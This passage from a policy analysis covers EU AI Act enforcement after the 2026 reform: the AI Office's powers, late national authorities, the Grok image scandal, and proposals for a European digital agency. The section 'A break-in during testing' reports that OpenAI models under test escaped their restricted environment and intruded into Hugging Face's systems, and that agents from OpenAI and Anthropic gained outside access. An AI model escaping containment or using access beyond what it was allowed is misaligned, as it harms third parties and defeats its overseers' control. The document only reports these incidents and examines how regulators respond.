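| Ireland | Let the home authority act first on very large platforms | Gives the AI Office exclusive powers |

Governments also changed who would define the AI Office's powers. The Commission had proposed to set them out later in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under the supervision of national representatives. The Council of the European Union's February draft wrote most of them into the law instead, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the result as somewhat more restrictive for the Commission. Estonia still objected that the draft let the Commission add detail to those powers.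 The final law limits implementing acts mainly to procedure, including how companies can see the evidence against them and when limitation periods stop running.

Governments in the Council widened the AI Office's remit in one respect. The Commission's proposal covered a model and a system from "the same provider", so a developer might have avoided central supervision by setting up a separate company to sell its products. The Council closed this loophole by adding providers in the same undertaking.

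Some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission wanted to be responsible for this assessment when the AI Office supervised the system. Spain worried that this would create a conflict of interest, because the Commission would approve products that it later had to supervise. The February draft allowed the Commission to pass the assessments to notified bodies, and the final law requires it to do so. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the notified bodies act on the Commission's behalf.

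Parliament adopted the negotiated text as its formal position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. Sweden had complained that some of the changes would normally need a careful impact assessment first. The August deadline left little time for one and probably made governments more willing to accept a compromise on the AI Office. The 1992 single-market deadline had similarly helped bring about the medicines agency.

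### When the powers take effect

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's note, dates the start of the new regulation to 27 July 2026. It did not postpone the duties of model providers, which had applied since August 2025, or the Act's original prohibitions. The main enforcement dates are:

- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines.
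- **2 December 2026:** new prohibitions apply to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk duties start for sensitive uses such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk duties start for AI in products with their own EU safety laws.

The AI Office therefore already supervises the developer's recruitment tool, but it cannot yet enforce the duties that matter most to job applicants. The regulation attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards and partly to governments that were late in setting up national authorities.

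Even after December 2027, high-risk duties will generally not apply to a system already on the market unless its provider significantly changes the design. This resembles the old treatment of existing chemicals. The exemption should matter less for AI, because providers update software often, but it gives them a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid major changes. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

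### A network, a central regulator and no agency

AI oversight occupies more than one rung of Thatcher and Coen's ladder of institutions. The AI Board is a typical European regulatory network. For general-purpose models, the Commission is close to a single European regulator, because no national authority enforces the same rules.

The systems that moved in 2026 are also near the top of the ladder, but only for their providers. The AI Office decides on these providers, while national authorities help with inspections and still supervise most deployers. For every other AI system, including the Portuguese firm's recruitment tool, national authorities remain in charge and the AI Board coordinates them. The 2026 change was therefore a partial upgrade that divided the work mainly by who owns the model.

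The EU has given central AI oversight to the Commission itself rather than to a separate agency. In the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, every reference to the AI Office legally means the Commission. The office can therefore use wide discretion without breaching the Meroni doctrine, which limits what an agency may decide. But it lacks AMLA's protections, such as an independent executive board. Austria's complaint about political independence still applies, although a review clause in the Act requires the Commission to consider whether an EU agency is needed.

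## Failure signals in AI oversight

Whether the EU needs an AI agency depends partly on how well the national authorities do their work. The earlier cases suggest checking for five failure signals and for public failures with a clear date. At the end of 2026 there is still little evidence, because most duties for high-risk systems, which will probably take the most staff to enforce, do not apply yet. National authorities can already enforce the AI Act's prohibitions and, since August 2026, its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

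The AI Office is already a central body, so its weaknesses should be considered separately. If it reacts slowly to a dangerous model, the national authorities are not at fault, and giving the office more work would not help. The verdicts in the table cover only the national authorities and the AI Board.

| Signal | Main evidence | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal capacity | Nine of 27 countries had named both kinds of authority the Act requires | June 2026 | Present |
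| Home-authority leniency | National designs differ widely, but authorities have had few duties to enforce | September 2026 | Not yet testable |
| Non-binding results | The AI Board can only advise | Since 2024 | Present |
| Unfinished work | Technical standards are late, but standards bodies write them | October 2026 | Not yet testable for the authorities |
| Refusal to discipline peers | The Board has no procedure for ruling against a member | Since 2024 | Not yet testable |
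| Datable public failure | The Grok images and the Hugging Face intrusion mainly concerned other bodies | January and July 2026 | Absent |

### Authorities that arrived late

Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. One body can do both jobs. The available counts measure slightly different things, but they all show that many governments missed the deadline.

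- **Early 2025:** three countries had named both authorities, according to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.
- **Late July 2025:** 13 countries had announced no authority and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found a week before the deadline.
- **2 August 2025:** 14 countries had designated no authority, a figure that Rost takes from the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung. By that count, 13 had named at least one.
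- **March 2026:** the Commission's list of single contact points, the authorities that represent each country in dealings with the public and the EU, had eight entries, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.
- **17 June 2026:** nine countries had named both authorities, 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one authority, and six had named none, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.
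- **1 September 2026:** only Bulgaria still lacked a defined structure among EU countries, according to Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*.

The March figure understates how many countries had chosen an authority. An April copy of the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still omitted Denmark, Finland and Hungary, although all three had named contact points in national law. It also marked three of its eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. Cabas Arráiz attributes similar gaps to the time it takes to notify the Commission and update its databases.

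The September figure probably overstates progress because it counts Austria's AI service desk as the country's central authority. In June, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Austria had not yet appointed the desk or anyone else. The June count is therefore the safer measure, though it is already out of date for Germany. The upper house of the German parliament has since cleared the law that puts the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies.

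Even a country that has passed a law may not be ready. The June tracker lists Denmark as complete because a law in force since August 2025 names its authorities. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published in the Danish newspaper B.T. on 6 August, reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints. One possible explanation is that the 2025 law did not cover the transparency rules that had just come into force.

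*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* identified mostly ordinary causes of delay. French authorities reportedly struggled to agree on who would do what, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and an early election slowed Germany down. These delays do not suggest that governments were resisting the Act, and they should end once the laws pass.

A shortage of specialists could last much longer. The Act requires countries to give their authorities enough money, staff and equipment, but a country can name an authority without providing them. All 27 countries have named the bodies that will protect fundamental rights under the Act, mostly by listing existing organisations. Germany and Belgium each have 20 on the Commission's list, while Latvia and Hungary each have one, but these counts are a poor guide to how many people can examine an AI system.

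*EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that limited capacity and differences between national systems could make enforcement inconsistent. Officials hoped the contact points and stronger EU-level coordination would help, but expected no quick solution.

Spreading the work within a country can make the shortage of AI specialists worse. Ireland has made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities. If each needed two specialists, Ireland would have to find 30, nearly as many people as work in the AI Office's safety unit. Sharing specialists would reduce that number, and Ireland has planned a national AI office to coordinate the 15 bodies. The advantage of using existing bodies is that a medicines or transport regulator already knows the products that companies will build AI into.

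### Different designs and a choice of regulator

Cabas Arráiz mapped 72 authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. He classified 67 per cent of the 30 countries as spreading AI supervision across several bodies and 27 per cent as concentrating it in one. The categories are imprecise. He classes the Netherlands as concentrated, for example, but a Dutch draft law of April 2026 would give powers to ten authorities.

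| Country | Main design |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | The communications commissioner holds all the roles |
| Finland | Existing regulators share the work, including those for energy, transport and medicines |
| Hungary | The minister for enterprise development supervises the market |
| Italy | The national cybersecurity agency supervises the market |
| Poland | A new commission on AI would do so under a law still before parliament in June 2026 |
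| Spain | A specialised AI agency set up in 2023 works with other regulators |

Some of these designs could make an authority lenient. A minister whose job is to help companies grow has a reason to avoid a costly case against one of them, although the Act requires authorities to act independently and without bias. A cybersecurity agency has no such conflict, but it may know less about discrimination in recruitment than about cyberattacks. Both designs are reasons to watch how the authorities behave, but neither is proof that an authority has favoured anyone.

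National penalties differ less than the designs of national oversight do, because the Act sets common maximum fines. Each country writes its own rules below those limits and decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. The chance of an investigation may therefore matter more to a company than the maximum fine. If two countries would both fine a company €3 million for the same breach, but one has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it and the other 1 per cent, the expected fines are €300,000 and €30,000.

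In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He concludes that the threat to the single market now comes less from different national rules than from how countries enforce them.

Under the AI Act, moving to a country with a weak authority should protect a company less than it can under the GDPR. The Act has no single lead authority for a provider, so French officials can act against a system sold in France even if its maker is based in Malta. If nobody objects to the French measure within three months, the other countries must restrict the system too. French officials might still need help from Malta to get documents or inspect an office. When a system needs an outside assessment, its provider may be able to choose a notified body in another country, as the French breast implant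 maker PIP did in Germany.

Since the 2026 reform, a company may also be able to change supervisors by replacing another company's model with its own, much as banks can sometimes change supervisors by changing their size. Few companies would develop a model just for this reason, but those that can already choose between their own model and another company's could take supervision into account.

Italy's action against ChatGPT shows that a single national authority can also be stricter than the rest. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at OpenAI, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. Meanwhile, the other EU data protection authorities set up a task force to coordinate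 their work on ChatGPT.

Italy issued its order to OpenAI under the GDPR, and it could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. In 2024 the company's Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority. Italy could not now issue a similar order to OpenAI under the AI Act, because ChatGPT runs on the company's own model and the AI Office alone supervises it. The episode is therefore good evidence that national authorities can diverge, but we can learn little from it about whether they will be lenient with local companies.

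### Advice from the Board and late standards

The agenda for the AI Board's ninth meeting, held on 17 September 2026, covered enforcement priorities, recent incidents, cooperation between market surveillance authorities and assessments before products go on sale, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa thinks it looks like the agenda of a regulator with a caseload. But national authorities can still ignore the Board's advice.

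The Board's results are non-binding by design. CESR, the former network of securities regulators, shows that regulators may follow non-binding advice anyway, so the more useful test is whether national authorities change what they do after the Board agrees on something. There will be little to measure until these authorities begin supervising high-risk systems.

Technical standards are the clearest example of unfinished work. A system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Without a standard, the provider has to work out what, for example, adequate accuracy means, and a national authority may disagree. Late standards can therefore make enforcement slower and less consistent.

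In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to draft the standards for high-risk systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still under development.

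National market surveillance authorities did not cause this delay, because writing standards was not their job. A central AI regulator would face the same delay if it had to wait for the same two organisations. EASA avoids this problem in aviation by issuing its own certification specifications. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

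By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would. The Commission enforces the rules on models, so the lack of standards is not evidence against the network of national regulators.

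### When an authority does nothing

If a government names no authority, the Commission can open an infringement procedure against it, though this is slow. The procedure would be harder to use when an authority exists but never opens a case, because the Commission would have to show that the inaction broke EU law. The Danske Bank vote showed how easily regulators can disagree about when supervision is poor enough to be illegal.

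The Board cannot fill the gap. Its members do not vote on one another's cases, so they have had no chance to protect one another as the banking supervisors may have done. The weakness is in the law, and it is too early to say whether the regulators would use stronger powers if they had them.

When one country's authority is inactive, other countries can still act against a product sold in their own markets, but they cannot police how an organisation in that country uses it. Suppose that, after the high-risk duties start, a Danish employer lets a recruitment program reject candidates without competent human oversight. Neither the Swedish authority nor the AI Office could normally take over supervising that employer. If Denmark still had no working complaints route, the rejected candidates would have nowhere to complain under the AI Act, although they might be able to use discrimination or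 data protection law.

### The Grok images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the images showed children. Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same group as X, which the Commission already supervised as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act.

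| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Paris prosecutors | Added the images to an existing investigation of X | French criminal law |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents about Grok | Digital Services Act |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened a formal investigation | UK Online Safety Act |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation | Digital Services Act |
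| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry | GDPR |

The Commission took about four weeks to open a formal investigation and the Irish regulator about seven. Both were faster than the EU's usual procedures, but opening an investigation does not itself remove any images. X had restricted the tool in mid-January, before either opened a formal case. The British regulator opened its investigation two weeks before the Commission, so this case is not evidence that a central body reacts faster than a national one.

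The AI Act was of little use at the time because it did not specifically ban systems that make sexual images without consent, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on models. Legislators added a ban in the 2026 reform, which took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal began. A central regulator would have faced the same gap in the law.

### A break-in during testing

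In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident became public less than two weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the office could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions about it.

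Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission was looking into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests.

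It is unclear how far the Act applies to such incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a company releases a model or system. The exemption spares developers from treating every experiment as a product, and makes sense when an experiment can harm only the company running it. But the Hugging Face intrusion harmed another company while the models were still being tested. The *New York Times* called this a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

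Lawyers could argue against the exemption in at least two ways. The first argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's real systems. But the Act uses that term for tests that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well. The better argument is that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. If that duty covers a model before its release, the exemption cannot remove all responsibility for what happens during tests.

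It is also unclear whether the AI Office could tell a developer how to test an unreleased model. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Even if it can, examining a model is different from deciding how a company must run its tests, and a developer might challenge an order that concerned only unreleased work. The exemption would be a weaker defence if customers could already use the model when the test took place.

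Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous AI agents. Scientific advisers at least partly disagreed and called for stronger oversight of models that companies use internally. As with Grok, the incident did not show that national authorities had failed, because the Commission was already responsible for the rules on models.

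### Forty people at the centre

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. After revelations about Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, Müller had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules. In July, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The difference is small and may reflect different dates or definitions.

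The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority plans to have about five staff for each firm it supervises directly. At that ratio, 40 AI Office staff could supervise eight companies. The comparison is rough, because inspecting a bank's records and testing an AI model are different jobs, and some of the AI Office's other staff also work on enforcement. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also help, but the 2026 reform gave the office a large group of AI systems to supervise in addition to the models.

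Virkkunen replied that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's work and that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos. That access depended on the company's goodwill. She added that from August 2026 companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give the AI Office access to their models.

The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The news service MLex reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients. The office asked how the companies were complying with the Act and put additional questions to providers of models that pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

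The duties of model providers took effect in August 2025, more than a year before the office made a formal demand. Legislators caused most of that delay by postponing the office's enforcement powers by a year. The office first used those powers three weeks after getting them. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small team find breaches that companies do not report, if it has enough people to follow up.

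Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said after the hacking incidents that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules and has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations.

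The Commission also has to coordinate its own teams. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so one team supervises it under the Digital Services Act while the AI Office supervises the underlying model. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. This will be harder because the teams need a company's consent before they share information from their cases.

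## Proposals for a central AI or digital authority

The AI Act's review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2029 on whether an EU agency is needed to correct weaknesses in the Act's enforcement. By August 2028 the Commission must also assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and report on the resources of national authorities and the fines they have imposed. It must assess enforcement again by August 2031, and may propose an agency then too.

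The July 2026 reform did not change these dates. The Council of the European Union's final text amends Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112. But the reform postponed the high-risk duties, so the 2029 report will be based on less experience. By then, the duties will have applied for 20 months instead of three years for uses such as recruitment, and for one year instead of two for AI in products with their own safety laws.

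The Commission also has an interest in the answer, because an agency would probably take over some of its powers. Its past reviews give some reason for concern. According to *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (de Streel and Meyers, 2025), the Commission's 2020 and 2024 evaluations of the GDPR tended to play down the law's harm to innovation, particularly in smaller technology firms. One remedy, suggested in CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), is for the European Court of Auditors to review the EU's digital laws regularly. In the Danske case, where the auditors had no stake, they criticised the EBA's board plainly.

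### The independent office Parliament wanted

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act relied on national authorities, with an AI Board to coordinate them. Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to replace the board with a more central AI Office, as PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook* reported. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

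Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains that Parliament's position would have made the AI Office an independent body with legal personality. Member states would have controlled it through a management board, on which the Commission and the EU's bodies for data protection, fundamental rights and cybersecurity would also have had seats. The final Act kept the name but put the office inside the Commission.

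### What each proposal would move

Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asks whether the EU still needs a dedicated agency now that the AI Office exists. He argues that a stronger EU body could make policy more coherent, assess risks better and support international cooperation, and that it would help the EU depend less on foreign technology. The other main proposals are for a central authority that would cover AI together with other digital laws, or that would start with a different digital law.

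CERRE, a think tank on regulation, wants a European Digital Agency modelled on the ECB's system of bank supervision. The agency could take over the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a law on fair competition for very large "gatekeeper" companies. It could also take over the powers that networks of national regulators have over companies operating across the EU. National regulators would handle complaints, check that companies followed the agency's decisions, and continue to supervise smaller firms.

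CERRE proposes merging BEREC with the European Board for Digital Services, the network of national platform regulators, to avoid starting from nothing. This may be difficult because governments have twice refused to turn BEREC into a full agency, and BEREC objects even to a stronger support office.

CERRE's members include companies that the agency would supervise. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the 2025 paper, along with two national telecoms regulators. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com did the same for the 2026 paper. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents. A large company may prefer one predictable regulator even if it is strict, so this support is weak evidence that the agency would be lenient. It is still relevant, especially because the design includes a committee of regulated firms, their competitors and users.

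Zenner and Koomen propose to reach a similar result in three steps:

1. **A cooperation forum, from 2027.** The networks and agencies responsible for data, platforms, AI, cybersecurity, telecoms, competition and digital finance would share information and write joint guidance. The forum would copy one that British regulators already run, and it would have no binding powers.
2. **A Digital Enforcement Agency, during the EU's 2028–2034 budget.** The EU would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages spending programmes, into an enforcement agency with 450 to 500 staff.
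3. **Treaty change.** Governments would create a firmer legal basis for independent enforcement agencies, including one for competition and one for cybersecurity.

Zenner heads the parliamentary office of Axel Voss, the German MEP who criticised the Commission's working methods after the hacking incidents. He and Koomen expect less opposition to converting an existing body, which already has offices and administrative staff, and whose current role has few defenders. However, executive agencies cannot investigate or fine companies, so the EU would still have to pass a founding law for the new agency and amend each digital law involved. This would give opponents many chances to block it. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units, a figure based on planned rather than current posts.

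The second step would let the agency take over a cross-border data protection case from national authorities, but only if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had broken down. Zenner and Koomen model this on the EBA's procedure for breaches of EU law, which failed in the Danske case. Their version does not require regulators to vote against a colleague, but it relies on the Commission, which they acknowledge hesitates to act against governments whose support it needs for new laws.

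Bruegel would create a narrower agency, for the largest platforms only.

| Proposal | What would move from national authorities | What would move from the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| CERRE | Cases against companies operating across the EU | Enforcement of the AI Act and both platform laws |
| Zenner and Koomen, step two | Cross-border data cases in which national enforcement has failed | Investigations, inspections and fines under the same three laws |
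| Bruegel | Nothing | Investigations, inspections and fines under the Digital Services Act |

### A tariff threat as a game

Bruegel argues for an agency mainly because the Commission is exposed to foreign pressure. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and also fines American technology companies, so the US government can use tariffs to bargain over a fine. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) concluded that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. In March 2026 Bruegel presented the argument as a simple game-theoretic model.

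The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against a US company, and the US decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement is worth B to the EU and costs the US L. A tariff starts a trade war, which costs the EU W and the US V. Bruegel assumes that enforcement is worth more to the EU than it costs the US (B > L), and that a trade war would cost the EU more than enforcement is worth (W > B). The table uses invented values that fit these assumptions: B = 10, L = 6, W = 15 and V = 8. Each cell gives the EU's result first.

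| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | −5, −14 | 10, −6 |
| **EU does not enforce** | −15, −8 | 0, 0 |

If neither side can make a binding threat, the EU enforces, because this leaves it 10 better off whatever the US does. The US imposes no tariff, because a tariff leaves it 8 worse off whatever the EU does. The EU gets 10 and the US loses 6.

The result changes if the US can convince the EU that it will retaliate against any enforcement, even when retaliating leaves the US worse off. The EU then gives in, because giving in brings it 0 and enforcing brings −5.

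An independent agency removes the bottom row of the table, because the politicians who fear the tariff can no longer stop the case. The US then gets −14 if it imposes the tariff and −6 if it doesn't. It has no reason to impose the tariff, since nobody can give it what it wants in return.

This last step is the most doubtful. If the US is willing to retaliate against the Commission at its own expense, it might do the same against an agency, and the EU would end up with −5 instead of the 0 it would get by giving in. Bruegel argues that the US could not keep paying for a tariff that never changed anything. That is plausible over several years but less certain for a single case. If the US retaliates anyway with probability p, the EU can expect B − pW from having an agency. This is better than giving in only if p is below B/W, which is two-thirds in the example. A more damaging trade war lowers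 this threshold, so the EU would have to be more confident that the US would back down.

The US could also redirect its pressure to governments and Parliament, which could still weaken the law or cut the agency's budget. Two of Bruegel's examples of the Commission giving way, a digital levy in 2021 and a cloud certification scheme in 2024, concerned rules the EU was still preparing, so an independent enforcer would have made no difference to either.

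Britain already has an independent regulator, Ofcom, but the threats have continued there. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation over Ofcom's investigation of X, although the British government cannot tell Ofcom to drop a case. Bruegel regards such threats as empty.

The evidence that pressure has changed EU enforcement is mixed. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats. They also cite reports that Ursula von der Leyen held back a fine on Google in early 2026. But the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and it has fined Google €890 million despite looming US tariffs, according to a Euronews headline. Bruegel found no evidence so far that the Commission had applied the digital laws wrongly. It does see a growing risk that the Commission might give in to pressure, or might punish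 foreign companies too harshly to help European ones.

### Why Bruegel would start with platforms

Bruegel argues that a separate agency's distance from the officials who write the law matters most while the rules are still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, before all of the Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. Bruegel would therefore leave AI enforcement with the Commission for now and reconsider once the rules have settled.

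It would also leave the Digital Markets Act with the Commission, because that law overlaps closely with competition policy and the Commission's teams benefit from working together. An agency enforcing the Act would also run the greatest risk of a legal challenge.

The Digital Services Act is under the most political pressure, because it affects what people can say online. In July 2025 staff of a US House of Representatives committee called the law a "foreign censorship threat", and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the bill that would have applied it there. The law's main duties are unlikely to change soon, and Commission guidelines increasingly spell out what platforms must do, which leaves an agency less discretion. Bruegel proposes an agency with the same structure as AMLA. It estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff for the 21 platforms and search engines then covered,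 and would take three to four years to set up.

However, the July 2026 reform has made this separation harder, because it put AI systems in very large platforms under the AI Office. If a separate agency took over the platforms, two EU bodies would supervise the same service. For example, the agency would supervise ChatGPT as a search engine, and the AI Office would supervise it as an AI system. The EU could avoid this by also giving the agency those AI systems, but that would start to move AI enforcement before Bruegel thinks it is ready.

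In response to the worry about unstable rules, Zenner and Koomen argue that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have applied for two years by the time their proposed agency starts. This is fair for the rules on models but less convincing for those on high-risk systems, which will only just have begun to apply when the new budget period starts in 2028.

### Upward or sideways

The proposals mix taking power from national authorities with taking it from the Commission. These changes need different justifications, and some premises support one change but weaken the case for the other.

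| Premise | Moving power from states to the EU | Moving power from the Commission to an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is fragmented | For | For, if the agency covers several laws |
| Experts are scarce | For | Against, at least during the transfer |
| Politics distorts enforcement | For, if the pressure is national | For, if the pressure is on the Commission |
| AI rules are unstable | Little effect | Against, for now |
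| EU law limits agencies' discretion | No obstacle if the Commission receives the power | Against broad powers |
| New bodies cost money | Against, unless national savings are large | Against |
| National governments resist | Against | Weaker objection, but the Commission resists |

EU digital regulation is fragmented, but the number of laws and bodies is weak evidence of how well it performs. Zenner and Koomen count 171 digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies that help apply them. CERRE counts nearly 90 laws, so the total depends heavily on what is defined as a digital law. TikTok's recommendation system is a better illustration, since it has to comply with four EU laws that different authorities oversee. Moving AI enforcement to the EU level would reduce differences between countries but not between laws. Zenner and Koomen report that even within the Commission, the AI Office and the platform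 teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes. An agency for AI alone could make coordination harder, which is an argument for CERRE's broader design.

**Scarce expertise** is a reason to pool specialists, but the EU can do this without transferring legal powers to a central body. The AI Act's scientific panel can advise national authorities that ask for help, as Marcelin notes, so a small country can get expert help and keep its own authority. The panel cannot replace permanent inspectors, but a central body would have to find them too. Zenner and Koomen cite a 76 per cent staffing shortfall in the Commission's supervision under the Digital Markets Act. The 2026 reform calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, but only in a recital and subject to the EU's budget procedure.

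On the **legal limits**, CERRE cites the Banco Popular judgment as confirmation that the EU may give an agency clearly defined powers. The judgment does confirm this, but it also left the Commission answerable for a plan that mixed technical and discretionary choices. Deciding whether a developer has done enough about a model's systemic risks involves a similar mix. Bruegel considers the AI Act relatively safe from a Meroni challenge because enforcing it mostly means checking products against requirements. That argument is more persuasive for a duty to keep documents up to date than for a judgement about systemic risk. Zenner and Koomen would reduce the legal risk by letting the Commission keep deciding which companies fall under the strictest rules, but a foreign government could then pressure the Commission over that decision instead.

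A central agency for platforms would be easier to fund than one for AI. The largest platforms already pay a supervisory fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, which the EU could redirect to an agency. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers, so an AI agency would need a new charge or more public money.

National resistance to a central regulator has weakened a little. Ireland wants to keep its role as host to American platforms, and Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities, but in October 2025 ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator. Giving an agency only powers the EU already holds would threaten national governments less, because it would leave their own powers alone and could give their regulators seats on the agency's board.

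The Commission may be the bigger obstacle to that move. As de Streel and Meyers point out, it has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws, so it would normally have to propose its own loss of power. They suggest a smaller step that needs no agency, separating the Commission's enforcement staff from those who write laws and pursue industrial policy. This would be quicker, but the same commissioners would still take the final decisions. The EU's budget calendar adds some urgency. Bertuzzi reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that Koomen warned the next opportunity would come only in seven years.

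### Without a shared court or legislature

Outside the EU, cooperation on AI oversight is still on the lowest rungs of Thatcher and Coen's ladder. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models, have formed an international network, but it has no legal powers. In 2026 Finland and Norway began an initiative for an international body to monitor AI.

A monitoring body could be useful even without the power to give orders, because it would give governments a common set of facts. It would have to leave the remedy to national authorities, as the EBA had to after its 2011 stress test. It would also depend on governments or companies for access to unreleased models, unless national laws gave it a right of entry.

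The EU could go further than this because its members had already accepted a common legislature and court. A majority of governments could create ESMA, and Britain had to accept the Court's ruling on the agency's powers. Each country would have to consent to join an international AI body, and could leave if it disliked the body's decisions. In aviation, the treaty organisation planned in the 1990s failed over the similar problem of how it could make binding rules.
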